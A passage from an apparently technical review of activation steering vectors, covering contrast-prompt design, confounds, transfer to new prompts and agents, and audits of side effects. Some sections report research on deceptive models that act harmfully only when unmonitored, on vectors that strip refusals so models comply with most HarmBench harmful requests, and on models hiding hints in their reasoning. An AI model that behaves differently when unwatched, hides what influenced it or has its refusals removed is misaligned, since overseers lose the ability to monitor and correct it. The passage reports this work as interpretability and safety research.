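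The cosine similarities between vectors from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Repeated samples of 200 or more questions with the same prompt type gave cosines above 0.99, so noise doesn't explain the low values. Token position explains some of them, because the activation comes from the answer token if the prompt includes an answer and from the token just before the answer if it doesn't. But the vectors taken before the answer had cosines of only 0.32 to 0.44 with one another, so the wording made a large difference even at a fixed position.

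Despite these differences, the vectors steered about equally well. Braun and colleagues measured how much each vector raised the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour relative to its score for the other answer. Averaged over the 36 datasets, all seven prompt types had a positive effect, and none was consistently best. However, steering moved about a third of individual answers the wrong way, with a range of 3% to 50% across datasets. In the six datasets that were hardest to steer, some prompt types had a negative effect even on average.

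In the thesis that extends this work, Braun found that a behaviour that was easy to steer with one type of prompt was usually easy to steer with the others. Many of the correlations across datasets exceeded 0.8. The correlations across individual questions were much more mixed, and the vector built from worked examples alone correlated negatively with many of the others. Vectors with similar average effects therefore often changed the answers to different questions.

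Braun interprets the vectors as different straight-line approximations to a behaviour that the model represents in a more complicated way. Different confounds could also produce these results. For example, a vector that also makes the model more agreeable would help on questions where "yes" shows the behaviour and hurt where "no" does. The test scored only the choice between two answers, so it could not separate these explanations. It also used only one question format, which Braun notes may have favoured vectors from one of the prompt types.

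### Whether different directions can capture one concept

Two vectors with a low cosine similarity can still share a concept. If two unit vectors share one component and are otherwise orthogonal, the shared component has length 0.26 when their cosine is 0.07, and 0.61 when it is 0.37. Both vectors push the model along the shared direction, and a larger steering strength can compensate for a weak push. The rest of each vector may have no effect, or it may change something the researcher didn't measure. Two vectors can also produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms, as the harmfulness and refusal directions did.

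Training on identical data can produce different directions. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), models learned what a codename stood for, such as a function that divides by four. The researchers trained a steering vector for the task several times, changing only the random seed. The resulting vectors had low cosine similarity to one another and to the difference between activations for the real concept and the codename. This shows that the task doesn't determine a unique direction when the direction is found by training. A difference of means has no random seed, however, so if two of them differ by more than sampling noise, the cause must be the prompts or the procedure.

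Vectors can also be similar to each other and still fail to change a model's behaviour. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect more honestly how it reached its answer. In Qwen3.5 9B, vectors from different kinds of cue had cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64, far above chance, but steering with them had no effect on behaviour.

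A more informative test would split each vector into the part it shares with the others and the part specific to its prompts, then steer with each part separately. If the shared part produced the whole effect, the vectors would be imperfect copies of one direction. If the prompt-specific parts also changed the model's behavior, the researcher could compare the resulting outputs to find out what else those parts contained.

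### What to subtract

Changing the negative prompts can change the concept. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "This film is wonderful". A researcher can contrast it with "This film is awful", which expresses the opposite opinion, or with "This film lasts two hours", which expresses none.

Suppose that neutral sentences have an average activation $\mu_0$. Let $e$ be the shift that opinions of both kinds share, such as emphatic language, and let $s$ be the shift toward positive sentiment. Positive sentences then average $\mu_0 + e + s$ and negative ones $\mu_0 + e - s$, which gives three possible vectors:

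| Contrast | Result |
|---|---|
| Positive minus negative | $2s$ |
| Positive minus neutral | $e + s$ |
| Average of positive and negative, minus neutral | $e$ |

Subtracting sentences with the opposite sentiment isolates the sentiment, while subtracting neutral sentences also keeps opinionated language in general. The best choice depends on the purpose. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) aims to strengthen a subject such as politics without favouring a side. The usual vector, positive minus negative, had a win ratio of 0.64 on prompts from the positive side but 0.16 on prompts from the negative side, because it suppressed the negative side. The paper proposes subtracting neutral sentences from the average of both sides instead.

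A concept like "aquariums" has no natural opposite. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, needed vectors for such words to test whether a model notices when a researcher adds a concept to its activations. He recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracted the average activation for 100 baseline words, including "desks", "honey", "galaxies" and "justice".

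If $h(w)$ is the activation for a word $w$ and $m_B$ is the average activation over the baseline words $B$, the vector for $w$ is $h(w) - m_B$. Replacing $B$ with another list $B'$ adds the same offset, $m_B - m_{B'}$, to every word's vector.

This addition is small if both lists are random samples of the same kind of word. If activations vary independently from word to word, two vectors for the same word, computed with separate 100-word baselines, have an expected cosine of about 1/1.01, or 0.99. The addition can be much larger if the two lists contain different kinds of words. If the new average lies as far from the old one as a typical word does, in an unrelated direction, the cosine falls to about 0.71, and adding more words of the same kind won't raise it.

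Lindsey's baseline consists of nouns, mostly for physical things. It contains no verbs or names of people, although he tested both. With this baseline, the vectors for Albert Einstein and Marie Curie would both include whatever distinguishes a famous person's name from an ordinary noun. If a model reported a thought about a scientist, this shared part could have contributed to the report. Lindsey acknowledges that the vectors may carry meanings other than the intended one and recommends trying different ways of obtaining the vectors.

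Later studies have varied the method. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) extends it to 500 concepts, again with 100 common nouns as the baseline. The cosines between these vectors average only 0.03, but their standard deviation is 0.28, about 20 times what random directions would give, so many of the vectors must overlap considerably or point in partly opposite directions. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses 99 baseline words and reads the activation at the word itself, in the sentence "Here is a word". *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) uses 50 baseline words for simple nouns, but 20 sentences about a contrasting concept for more complex ideas. These studies also differ in their models and tests, so comparing their results would not isolate the effect of the baseline. An experiment could isolate it by changing only the baseline words and checking whether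 the model still reports the same concepts.

### Stable vectors from two million stories

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, name an opposite for every concept and use it as the negative side of the contrast. They argue that subtracting the average of many other emotions from "calm" would mostly capture the difference between pleasant and unpleasant feelings, because most of the other emotions are unpleasant. Contrasting calm with anxiety makes the intended comparison explicit, but it doesn't remove the difference in pleasantness, since calm is usually more pleasant than anxiety.

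The researchers wrote or edited a short description of each of 1,036 contrasts, such as honest work toward a goal versus exploiting the reward system. Two language models then wrote about two million stories in five languages and ten genres, for about $500 in total. For each pair of stories, one of the models wrote a shared setup, then one version for the concept and one for its opposite. The steering vector is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of stories.

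To measure reliability, Scherbakov and colleagues split the stories for each contrast into two halves, each with 500 stories per side, and built a vector from each half. The median cosine between the two vectors was 0.994 to 0.995 in the three models tested. With only 8 stories per side, it was 0.39 to 0.47, but those vectors still classified other stories fairly well, with median AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.93. A vector evidently needs far fewer stories to be useful for classification than to have a stable direction.

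The near-perfect agreement shows that another 500 stories from the same process would give almost the same vector, but it can't rule out a confound shared by all the stories. If the language models tended to give honest characters happy endings, both vectors would partly represent happy endings. Noël's directions agreed even more closely across halves of the tasks and still changed greatly when the framings changed.

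Splitting the stories by the language model that wrote them is a more demanding test. The median cosine between the two models' vectors fell to about 0.87, with a similar number of stories per vector. If the differing parts are again at right angles, about 13% of each vector's squared length is specific to the model that wrote the stories. Classification barely changed, and a vector from one model's stories still separated the other's with a median AUROC of at least 0.993. A classification score can therefore stay high despite a real change in the vector's direction. This test would also miss any writing habit that both models share.

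Vectors were more stable when the two sides of a contrast differed more in vocabulary (correlations of 0.59 to 0.65). Truthfulness versus lying and loyalty versus betrayal were among the least stable 5% of contrasts in every model. Stability may therefore partly reflect how easily a concept can be recognised from individual words.

A high cosine between halves should also be compared with the cosines between different concepts. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports this comparison for emotions in a speech model, using vectors built from separate groups of speakers. Two anger vectors had a cosine of 0.65 with each other, while anger and surprise had a cosine of 0.60. Two happiness vectors had a cosine of 0.60, while happiness and surprise had a cosine of 0.59. The anger and happiness vectors hardly distinguished the intended emotion from surprise, another lively emotion, and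 steering toward such emotions tended to miss the target. Sadness vectors were much closer to each other than to the vectors for any other emotion, and steering toward sadness did not have this problem.

Scherbakov and colleagues also tested whether their vectors steer. At the best layer and strength, the average rating was 1.18 to 1.27, on the same kind of combined 0-to-2 scale as in the planted-topic experiment. This result is better evidence than the vectors' stability that they contain the intended concepts. But a response can also express something else without losing points, as long as it stays relevant and fluent.

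## Tests on prompts unlike those used to build the vector

Held-out questions from the original dataset are a weak test of a steering vector because they can have the same confounds as the questions used to build it. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, 2024) also tested vectors on prompts unlike the originals. They used 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them written by a language model, about traits and beliefs such as an interest in science or a desire to avoid shutdown. They built the vectors with Contrastive Activation Addition and steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5 14B Chat.

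### Questions that move the wrong way

Before changing the prompts, Tan and colleagues checked how consistently each vector worked on its own dataset. They measured how much higher the model scored the answer showing the behaviour than the other answer, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a straight line to the seven results and called its slope the vector's steerability. They also calculated a slope for each question, and in several datasets almost half of these slopes were negative, meaning the vector moved the answer away from the intended behaviour. The choice of layer does not explain this, because a new search on the worst datasets found nearly the same best layer as before.

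The answer format explained part of the variation. Tan and colleagues had randomly assigned the answer showing the behaviour to (A) or (B) and, where the options were "Yes" and "No", to one of those words. The vectors still generally worked better on questions where "Yes" showed the behaviour. They also worked better with one letter than the other, but the favoured letter differed between datasets.

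A vector can have good average steerability and still fail on half of the questions. Suppose a vector raises the score for the intended behaviour by 1 per unit of strength, and also raises "Yes" relative to "No" by 1.5. Its steerability is 2.5 where "Yes" shows the behaviour and −0.5 where "No" does. If half of the questions are of each kind, the average is 1, but the vector lowers the score on every question where "No" shows the behaviour. Some of the real datasets had two clusters of steerability values like these, with one cluster below zero.

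Randomising the answers makes "Yes" equally common on both sides of the contrast, but this removes the "Yes" component from the vector only if the shift from "No" to "Yes" is equally large in both halves of the dataset. If the model represents "Yes" more strongly in questions where that answer shows the behaviour, some of the shift remains. Alternatively, the vector may contain no "Yes" component, and the later layers may respond more readily when "Yes" is the target. Tan and colleagues did not separate these explanations. In many datasets, most of the variation was unrelated to letters or to "Yes" and "No".

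### Adding an instruction to the prompt

Tan and colleagues tested transfer by keeping the questions and adding a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. For a dataset about surveillance, the sentence was "You believe you are not being watched by humans" or its opposite. They tested ordinary vectors on prompts with either sentence in the user's message. They also built vectors with one sentence in the system prompt and tested them with the opposite sentence in the user's message.

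Steerability on the original prompts predicted steerability on the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen. On average, the vectors worked less well on the changed prompts, especially in Qwen, and they transferred badly for several behaviours.

Later papers cite this study as evidence both that steering vectors transfer well and that they transfer poorly. The high correlations only partly show that the vectors transfer well, because a rank correlation measures the order of the datasets, not the size of the effect. If every vector lost half of its effect on the changed prompts, the correlation would still be perfect. The changes were also modest. Tan and colleagues note that they varied the prompts but not the inputs, so the vectors were tested on the same kind of question in the same format. Any confound with the answer format would therefore carry over too.

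For a more direct measure, they divided the steerability of an imported vector by that of a vector built for the new prompts. If $v_A$ comes from prompt set $A$ and $v_B$ from prompt set $B$, the relative steerability on $B$ is

$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, B)}{s(v_B, B)}.$$

A relative steerability of 1 means that the imported vector works as well as the native one. Relative steerability tended to be lower when the unsteered model behaved more differently under the two sets of prompts, although the correlations were weak (−0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen). Even a weak tendency is inconvenient because people often use steering to produce behaviour that a model does not normally show.

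Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama were mostly easy to steer in Qwen too, with a correlation of 0.769 on the original prompts and 0.586 on the changed ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. That could mean that some concepts are easier to steer in any model, or that some datasets isolate their concept better than others.

### From one kind of hint to another

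Vectors can also transfer almost perfectly to prompts unlike those used to build them, as the vectors for more honest reasoning did in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong option: a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of metadata, a suggestion for exploiting the grader or an unethical insider tip. Models often followed the hint without mentioning it. Each vector was the difference of means between responses that mentioned the hint and responses that did not.

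The researchers tested each vector on hints other than the one used to build it, using GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They also tested vectors for the professor's hint across GPQA and two other benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks). In Gemma 3 12B, professor vectors built and tested on the same benchmark raised the share of responses that mentioned the hint by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA. Vectors built on the other benchmarks did about as well. The same was true across hints, so the size of the effect depended mainly on the hint and benchmark used to test a vector and hardly at all on those used to build it.

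Steering had little effect overall in Qwen3.5 9B. The professor-hint vectors built from MMLU and BBH did nothing useful on those benchmarks but increased mentions of the hint on GPQA, so a vector that fails on its own dataset may still have captured something useful.

The cosine similarities only partly predicted transfer. In Gemma 3 12B, three of the four hint vectors had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, but the fourth did not align with them. The BBH vector transferred even though it did not align with the vectors from the other two benchmarks. One possible reason is that the researchers chose a layer separately for each setting, and the BBH vector came from an early layer. Later layers can turn one direction into another, so vectors from different layers may change the output in the same way even if their cosine is near zero.

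On MMLU, the vector raised the share of responses that chose the hinted option only from 32% to 35%. Among those responses, the share that failed to mention the hint fell from 31% to 5%. If the vector had merely drawn the model's attention to the hint, the model should have followed it more often than this, so that explanation is less likely. However, all the prompts were multiple-choice questions with one planted hint, so a vector for commenting on odd parts of a prompt would transfer just as well as one for honesty about what influenced the answer.

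### From chat to agents

Developers usually tune a steering vector in single-turn chat but may then use it in an agent, which calls tools and works over several turns. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared the two settings in six models, steering some toward refusal, some away from it and some in both directions. Each of the eight combinations of model and direction was tested on about 200 requests. The agent version put these requests in a common agent format with dummy tools that returned fixed results.

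A common summary of such a comparison is the gain ratio,

$$T = \frac{\Delta_{\text{agent}}}{\Delta_{\text{chat}}},$$

which divides the effect of steering in the agent by its effect in chat at the same strength. A ratio of 0.67 might mean that the vector is weaker in the agent, so that a higher strength would restore its effect. It might also mean that the agent has a lower ceiling, which no strength can exceed.

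Suppose the effect at strength $\alpha$ is $M\alpha/(m+\alpha)$, where $M$ is the ceiling and $m$ is the strength that produces half of it. In chat, let $M = 1$ and $m = 5$. In the agent, a weaker vector would have $m = 10$ and the same $M$, while a lower ceiling would mean $M = 2/3$ and the same $m$.

| Strength | Effect in chat | Effect in agent, weaker vector | $T$, weaker vector | Effect in agent, lower ceiling | $T$, lower ceiling |
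|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 45 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

At a strength of 5, the two agents look identical. The ratio is a single number that depends on two unknowns, the change in $M$ and the change in $m$, so a test at one strength cannot determine either.

In all five combinations in Pinto's data that qualified for this analysis, the ratio was below 1 at some strengths and above 1 at others. It ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.84 to 10.05 for Qwen2.5 7B steered toward refusal. A researcher who tested either model at only one strength could have concluded that agents weaken steering or that they amplify it.

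Pinto instead fitted an S-shaped curve to the results in each setting and compared the steering strengths at the midpoints. For Llama, the midpoint was about 21% higher in the agent than in chat, although the evidence for this shift weakened when Pinto excluded the highest strengths. For Gemma 3 12B, it was 38% lower. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was 37% lower when steering toward refusal and 64% lower when steering away from it. Llama's ratio was 1.00 at one strength and Qwen2.5 7B's was 1.04 at another, even though their midpoints had moved in opposite directions.

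The fitted ceilings in the two settings differed by at most 0.013, but Pinto does not conclude that only the strength needs adjusting. When a vector steers away from refusal, the curve ends near zero refusals in both settings, however many refusals there were to remove. A high strength can also make the text incoherent before the effect reaches its ceiling. When OLMo-2 7B was steered toward refusal, the agent's response rose almost to the maximum at a strength of 30 and fell to about zero at 43, after its text had broken down. The fitted curve would have implied the largest increase in required strength among these models, so Pinto excluded it.

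The vectors came from chat prompts, so the mismatch between those prompts and the agent setting could have caused the shifts. Pinto rebuilt the vector in the agent setting for one model. This limits how much the mismatch could explain in that model but leaves the question open for the others. In three model families, the added vector reached the final layer at 0.83 to 1.16 times its size in chat, so the longer agent prompts did not erase it.

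### Vectors from a single example

*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* tests vectors built from one prompt, which would rarely work on other prompts if transfer depended only on how many situations the contrast prompts covered. The researchers choose one prompt and one response, then use gradient descent to find a vector that makes the steered model very likely, or very unlikely, to give that response. They do not subtract averages, so the method has no positive and negative sides to balance.

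The first test used a model from Poser, a collection of models for research on deception. The model chooses a harmful action only when a scenario implies that nobody is monitoring it. Poser's creators had tried to find a vector for this behaviour using contrast prompts on which the model behaves well. Both adding and subtracting their vector produced harmful choices, which suggests that it disturbed the model without representing the choice between harmful and harmless actions.

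The best vector from a single example did much better. Adding it changed 93.4% of harmless choices to harmful ones, and subtracting it changed 83.4% of harmful choices to harmless ones. It caused few changes where it should have had no effect. Subtracting it changed 1.1% of choices that were already harmless, and adding it changed 15.9% of those that were already harmful.

Results depended heavily on the training example. For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers trained 24 vectors to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. The best made the model comply with 96.9% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, but only three exceeded 70%. For Llama 3.1 8B, they tuned a single vector on a handful of other prompts and reached 93.1%. When they instead started the unsteered model's response with "Here's a step-by-step", it complied with only 30.0% of requests, so the vector did more than make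 that opening phrase likely.

Narrow data can produce a vector that works broadly, but a researcher has to test it on other prompts to find out whether it does. How broadly an intervention works also depends on the method. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* fine-tunes one copy of a model on narrow examples of a behaviour and another on examples of its opposite, then subtracts one set of weight changes from the other. Changing the model's weights along this difference often generalised further than steering its activations.

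### Short invented texts and the model's own outputs

An experiment from November 2026 seems to contradict the coverage argument from survey sampling, which suggests that contrast prompts should resemble deployment. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without training it. This small model often repeats the same few lines of reasoning until it runs out of space. Astra changed 0.016% of its weights, and accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

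In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed that the edit is a form of activation steering that pushes activations along a fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the current activation. According to Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Astra found the direction by writing four pairs of short texts, each pairing productive reasoning with a version that repeated itself without making progress. It then took the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of text, over all tokens. Edits along this direction raised accuracy on a set of training problems from about 9% to between 33% and 55%, depending on the details of the edit, while a random direction reached 12.5%.

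Wang and colleagues found that the direction from eight short synthetic texts was substantially more effective than one from Qwen's own outputs, even though those texts are a poor sample of a small model's long attempts at mathematics problems.

Barry found a smaller difference. Instead of Astra's texts, he used passages of Qwen's own reasoning, which he labeled as looping or productive with a simple detector, and took the difference of means.

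| Source of the direction | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's invented texts | 69.6% | 51.7% | 59.7% |
| Qwen's own outputs | 65.4% | 47.8% | 60.4% |

The direction built from invented texts scored about four points higher than the one built from real outputs on the two mathematics benchmarks, but no higher on instruction following. For both directions, Barry used Qwen's own outputs to decide when and how strongly to steer, which may have partly compensated for the weakness of the direction built from real outputs.

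The invented texts probably have an advantage because the two texts in each pair contain the same reasoning and differ mainly in repetition. Qwen's own outputs represent deployment better, but their loops come late in a response and probably occur more often on difficult problems, so a contrast between looping and productive passages can also capture position in the text and problem difficulty.

Whether the invented texts or the real outputs give the better vector depends on the size of each one's error. Suppose the shift that looping causes in the invented texts has a cosine of 0.90 with the shift it causes in deployment, and the real outputs give the deployment shift plus a confound of equal length at a right angle to it. The vector from the real outputs then has a cosine of 0.71 with the deployment shift, so the invented texts are better. If the confound were a third as long, the cosine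 would be 0.95 and the real outputs would be better.

In the study of hints, building the vector from template completions instead of the models' real responses made almost no difference. Some of the completions mentioned the hint and others ignored it. The average effects of the two kinds of vector differed by at most 2 percentage points in all three models, and in Gemma 3 12B the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.80.

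Real outputs can also work very well with a different method. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) trained small sets of Qwen's weights on the model's own correct answers and found that 50 examples were enough. When Syed trained only a few nearly constant parts of the first three layers, the result was equivalent to adding a fixed vector at each layer. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, Syed's edits scored 39.5% on MATH-500 and Astra's scored 6.7%. Syed's edits scored higher at every limit up to 16,000 tokens, but at 32,000 Astra's scored 52.1% and Syed's 45.7%. Because Syed also used gradient training, the comparison does not establish which source of text is better. Combining the two edits raised the score to 62.2%, so they evidently did different things.

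Contrast prompts that resemble deployment text help when a concept's effect depends on the situation, but their realism does not make the two sides of the contrast comparable. A researcher could try to get both realism and comparability by taking Qwen's reasoning up to the point where it starts to loop, then pairing the looping continuation with one of the same length that makes progress.

### Three causes of failed transfer

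When a vector does fail on new prompts, the remedy depends on the cause. For a small strength $\alpha$, steering changes a measured behaviour on prompt $x$ by approximately $\alpha\, g(x)\cdot v$, where $g(x)$ describes how the measure responds to small changes in the activation. If we write the vector as the sum of its concept and confound terms and ignore noise, the change is

$$\alpha\Big[\, g(x)\cdot \bar d \;+\; \sum_j (p_j^+ - p_j^-)\; g(x)\cdot u_j \Big].$$

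Much of the effect on the original prompts may come from the confound term. A vector that promotes "Yes" scores well on questions where "Yes" usually shows the behaviour. If the new prompts ask for an essay, promoting "Yes" no longer raises the score, and only the concept term contributes. Balancing the contrast prompts would give a vector that does worse on the original test but better on the essays.

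A vector without confounds can still fail on new prompts that need a shift other than $\bar d$, as in the example where caution moves activations in one direction for medicine and another for law. Balancing cannot correct this, so the researcher needs contrast prompts about the new topics or a separate vector for them.

The same vector can also have a different effect because the unsteered model is more or less likely to show the behaviour on the new prompts. Suppose a vector multiplies the odds of a behaviour by about 7.4, which adds 2 to their logarithm. It raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but a probability of 95% only to 99% and one of 2% only to 13%. Nothing is wrong with the vector, and the researcher should adjust the strength or use a measure that does not flatten out near 0% and 100%.

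The denominator of relative steerability helps to tell these causes apart. If the native vector, built from the new prompts, also fails on them, the imported vector's origin is probably not the main problem. In the study of hints, even native vectors had almost no effect on Gemma 3 4B. If the native vector works and the imported one doesn't, the cause is more likely to be a confound or a different concept effect. The researcher can then rebuild the imported vector from its original topics with the suspected confound balanced. If the rebuilt vector works better on the new prompts, that suggests the confound was the cause. The comparison can mislead, however, because the native vector may itself work because of a confound in the new prompts.

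Tan and colleagues' results could have more than one cause. Their added sentences changed the baseline, but the team measured differences in the model's scores, which do not level off as probabilities do. They also found that vectors from two sets of prompts were less similar when the unsteered model behaved more differently under those prompts, with correlations of −0.63 in Llama and −0.86 in Qwen. The added sentence appeared on both sides of every pair, so its wording cancelled, and the model must have represented the difference between the two answers differently after reading it. The correlations with vector similarity were much stronger than those with relative steerability, so many vectors changed direction without losing a corresponding share of their effect.

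Steering helped Gemma 3 12B less on GPQA than on MMLU, even though GPQA had more room for improvement. The share of responses that mentioned the hint rose from 47% to 54% on GPQA, averaged over the four hints, and from 62% to 89% on MMLU with the professor's hint. Vectors built on GPQA did no better there than vectors built on other datasets, so more representative contrast prompts would probably not have closed the gap.

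## Audits of what a finished vector changes

A vector can pass every transfer test and still change many other behaviours. A researcher can audit the finished vector for these off-target effects by steering with it and measuring both the intended concept and behaviours that should stay the same.

Steering changes a measure $m$ by roughly $\alpha\, g_m \cdot v$, in the notation used for failed transfer. Both a confound in $v$ and the concept itself can change $m$. For example, if polite answers tend to be longer, a pure politeness vector will lengthen answers. An off-target effect alone therefore doesn't prove that the contrast prompts were faulty. The most informative measures are those that a suspected confound should change a lot and the concept should not change at all.

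### A repair that only changed the label

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos audited a vector that seemed to repair a model's reasoning. The model had to label sentence pairs, in the task described earlier, as "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first) or "contradiction". For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to herself". Llama 3.2 1B Instruct labelled the entailments almost perfectly but missed all 4,957 contradictions in one test set, because it answered "entailment" to practically everything.

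The researchers subtracted the average activation on failures from the average on successes and added the result at layer 13 of 16. When they steered only on the contradiction items, accuracy on those items rose to 100% and the entailment items were unaffected.

This is an extreme case of the label imbalance described earlier, because the model succeeds on a contradiction item exactly when it answers "contradiction". The paper describes the successes and failures inconsistently. According to the main text, the successes were nearly all entailment items. According to an appendix, both groups were contradiction items, with 100 successes from prompts with worked examples and 100 failures from prompts without them. The label is a confound in both versions, but only the appendix's version gives a vector that points toward "contradiction", as the steering results require. The worked examples are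 also a confound in that version.

The audit, which Yuan and Vlachos call Cross-Rule Transfer, has four steps:

1. Find logical rules on which the unsteered model is at least 95% accurate.
2. Steer on every item that uses those rules.
3. Measure the loss of accuracy and count the new errors that give the label the vector was meant to promote.
4. If accuracy stays at 95% or above, classify the vector as a repair of reasoning. If accuracy falls and the promoted label dominates the errors, classify it as a label override.

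Audit items must have the same possible answers as the original task. Trivia questions would not reveal that a vector pushes the model toward answering "contradiction", because that word is never a possible answer to them.

On 500 entailment items, steering with the difference-of-means vector cut Llama's accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the number of items it labeled as contradictions rose from 2 to 298. A vector from the first principal component cut accuracy similarly, to 44.2%, so the drop was not caused by using the difference of means.

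Llama wrote out its reasoning before giving the label, so Yuan and Vlachos could steer each stage separately. Steering only at the label produced the full repair, while steering only during the reasoning produced none. They also replaced the vector with a constant added to the label's score. On three other reasoning benchmarks, with 100 items each, this gave the same accuracy as the vector.

Two further controls are harder to interpret. Steering at layer 2 improved accuracy by only 15 percentage points and caused 3,465 side effects, so steering in the early layers was not a cleaner fix. The researchers also fitted a linear map from Llama's activations to Qwen3.5 9B's and used it to transfer the vector. The transferred vector raised Qwen's accuracy from 6.2% to 96.6%. They attribute this to a label direction that the models share, but a shared reasoning feature could transfer the same way.

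Qwen's own vector raised the model's accuracy on entailment items from 45.2% to 74.2% and reduced its false contradictions from 270 to 129. This could reflect either a label bias in the opposite direction from Llama's or a partial improvement in reasoning. The audit cannot distinguish between them in a model that starts so far below the 95% threshold. Yuan and Vlachos report the Qwen results only as supplementary evidence.

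Passing the audit is weaker evidence than failing it, because a pure label bias can also pass. Suppose a model scores "entailment" 6 points above "contradiction" on entailment items and 2 points above it on contradiction items. A bias of 4 points toward "contradiction" would correct every contradiction and leave every entailment right, so step 4 would classify it as a repair of reasoning. This may happen in practice. Yuan and Vlachos write that no steering strength fixes the contradictions without ruining the entailments, but their results table shows perfect accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0 and a collapse only at 1.5. Measuring the gap between the two labels' scores would reveal the bias at any strength. In the example, the gap on entailment items would shrink from 6 points to 2.

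### Vectors for rival concepts

When a concept has a natural competitor, a vector for one should not steer equally well toward the other. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for act utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. For each vector, they contrasted an instruction that defined the framework with a neutral request for a decision and its reasons. A language model scored every response from 0 to 1 on how well it applied each framework.

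Let $K(v)$ and $U(v)$ be the average Kantian and utilitarian scores after steering with $v$. The specificity of the two vectors is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(K(v_K) - K(v_U)\big) + \big(U(v_U) - U(v_K)\big)\Big].$$

If both vectors raised both scores by 0.3, each would look effective compared with the unsteered model, but the specificity would be zero. Xu and Sun set 1/12 as the smallest useful specificity.

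Asking for one framework in the prompt raised its score relative to the other's by about 0.75 to 1. In the main experiment, the vectors' effect stayed below 1/12 in all three models, for all three ways of computing the vectors and at both positive strengths. At the higher strength, between a twentieth and a third of the paired responses were identical word for word.

The contrast prompts explain much of this. The two vectors can be written as $v_K = s + d$ and $v_U = s - d$, where $s$ is the part they share and $d$ is the part that distinguishes them. Only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length came from $d$, which for vectors of equal length means a cosine similarity of 0.84 to 0.90. The shared part $s$ pointed in much the same direction as a vector for "apply an ethical framework" that didn't name one. Both sets of positive prompts contain that request, and subtracting neutral prompts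 doesn't remove it, just as subtracting neutral film reviews leaves opinionated language in a sentiment vector.

Weak steering was not the main reason for the result. At up to twice the vectors' natural length, only two pairs reached 1/12, both in one model, and in both pairs the utilitarian vector lowered the utilitarian score. The test can also detect vectors that work, since optimistic and pessimistic tone vectors built the same way each moved responses toward their own tone and passed in all three models at twice their natural length. The evidence on ethics comes from 32 test situations, and two scoring models agreed only weakly on the Kantian score, although they led to the same conclusions.

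### Side effects across many behaviours

An audit that tests for one competing concept finds only the overlap with that concept. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured 67 behaviours at once, from empathy to making minimal changes to code. They built each vector from about 50 prompt pairs and had a language model score the steered responses for every behaviour, mostly on a 1-to-4 scale. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built to change, and the researchers studied the side effects of those vectors.

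Two checks screened the test prompts before the main experiment. The construct check required steering toward a behaviour to change that behaviour's own score. The discriminant check required this change to be at least 1.5 times the largest change in any other behaviour. If an empathy vector raised empathy by 0.6 and lowered concision by 0.5, the ratio would be 1.2 and the prompts would fail. Prompts can fail the construct check because they give the behaviour no occasion to appear, as arithmetic questions would for empathy. The discriminant check rejects prompts on which another behaviour changes by a similar amount, so it is more likely to hide side effects than to create them.

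Side effects were still common. Steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of all measured pairs, and the median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma 3 4B was 1.09 points, when steering toward clear explanations of policy made the model volunteer more suggestions.

One pattern, elaboration versus terseness, accounted for about 64% of the variance. Response length explained at most 19%, so the change was mostly in content. The contrast prompts may share a confound, because a prompt that expresses a behaviour may tend to call for more elaboration than one that suppresses it. Alternatively, the models may respond to many kinds of steering by elaborating. Rebuilding the vectors from prompts balanced for elaboration would help separate these explanations.

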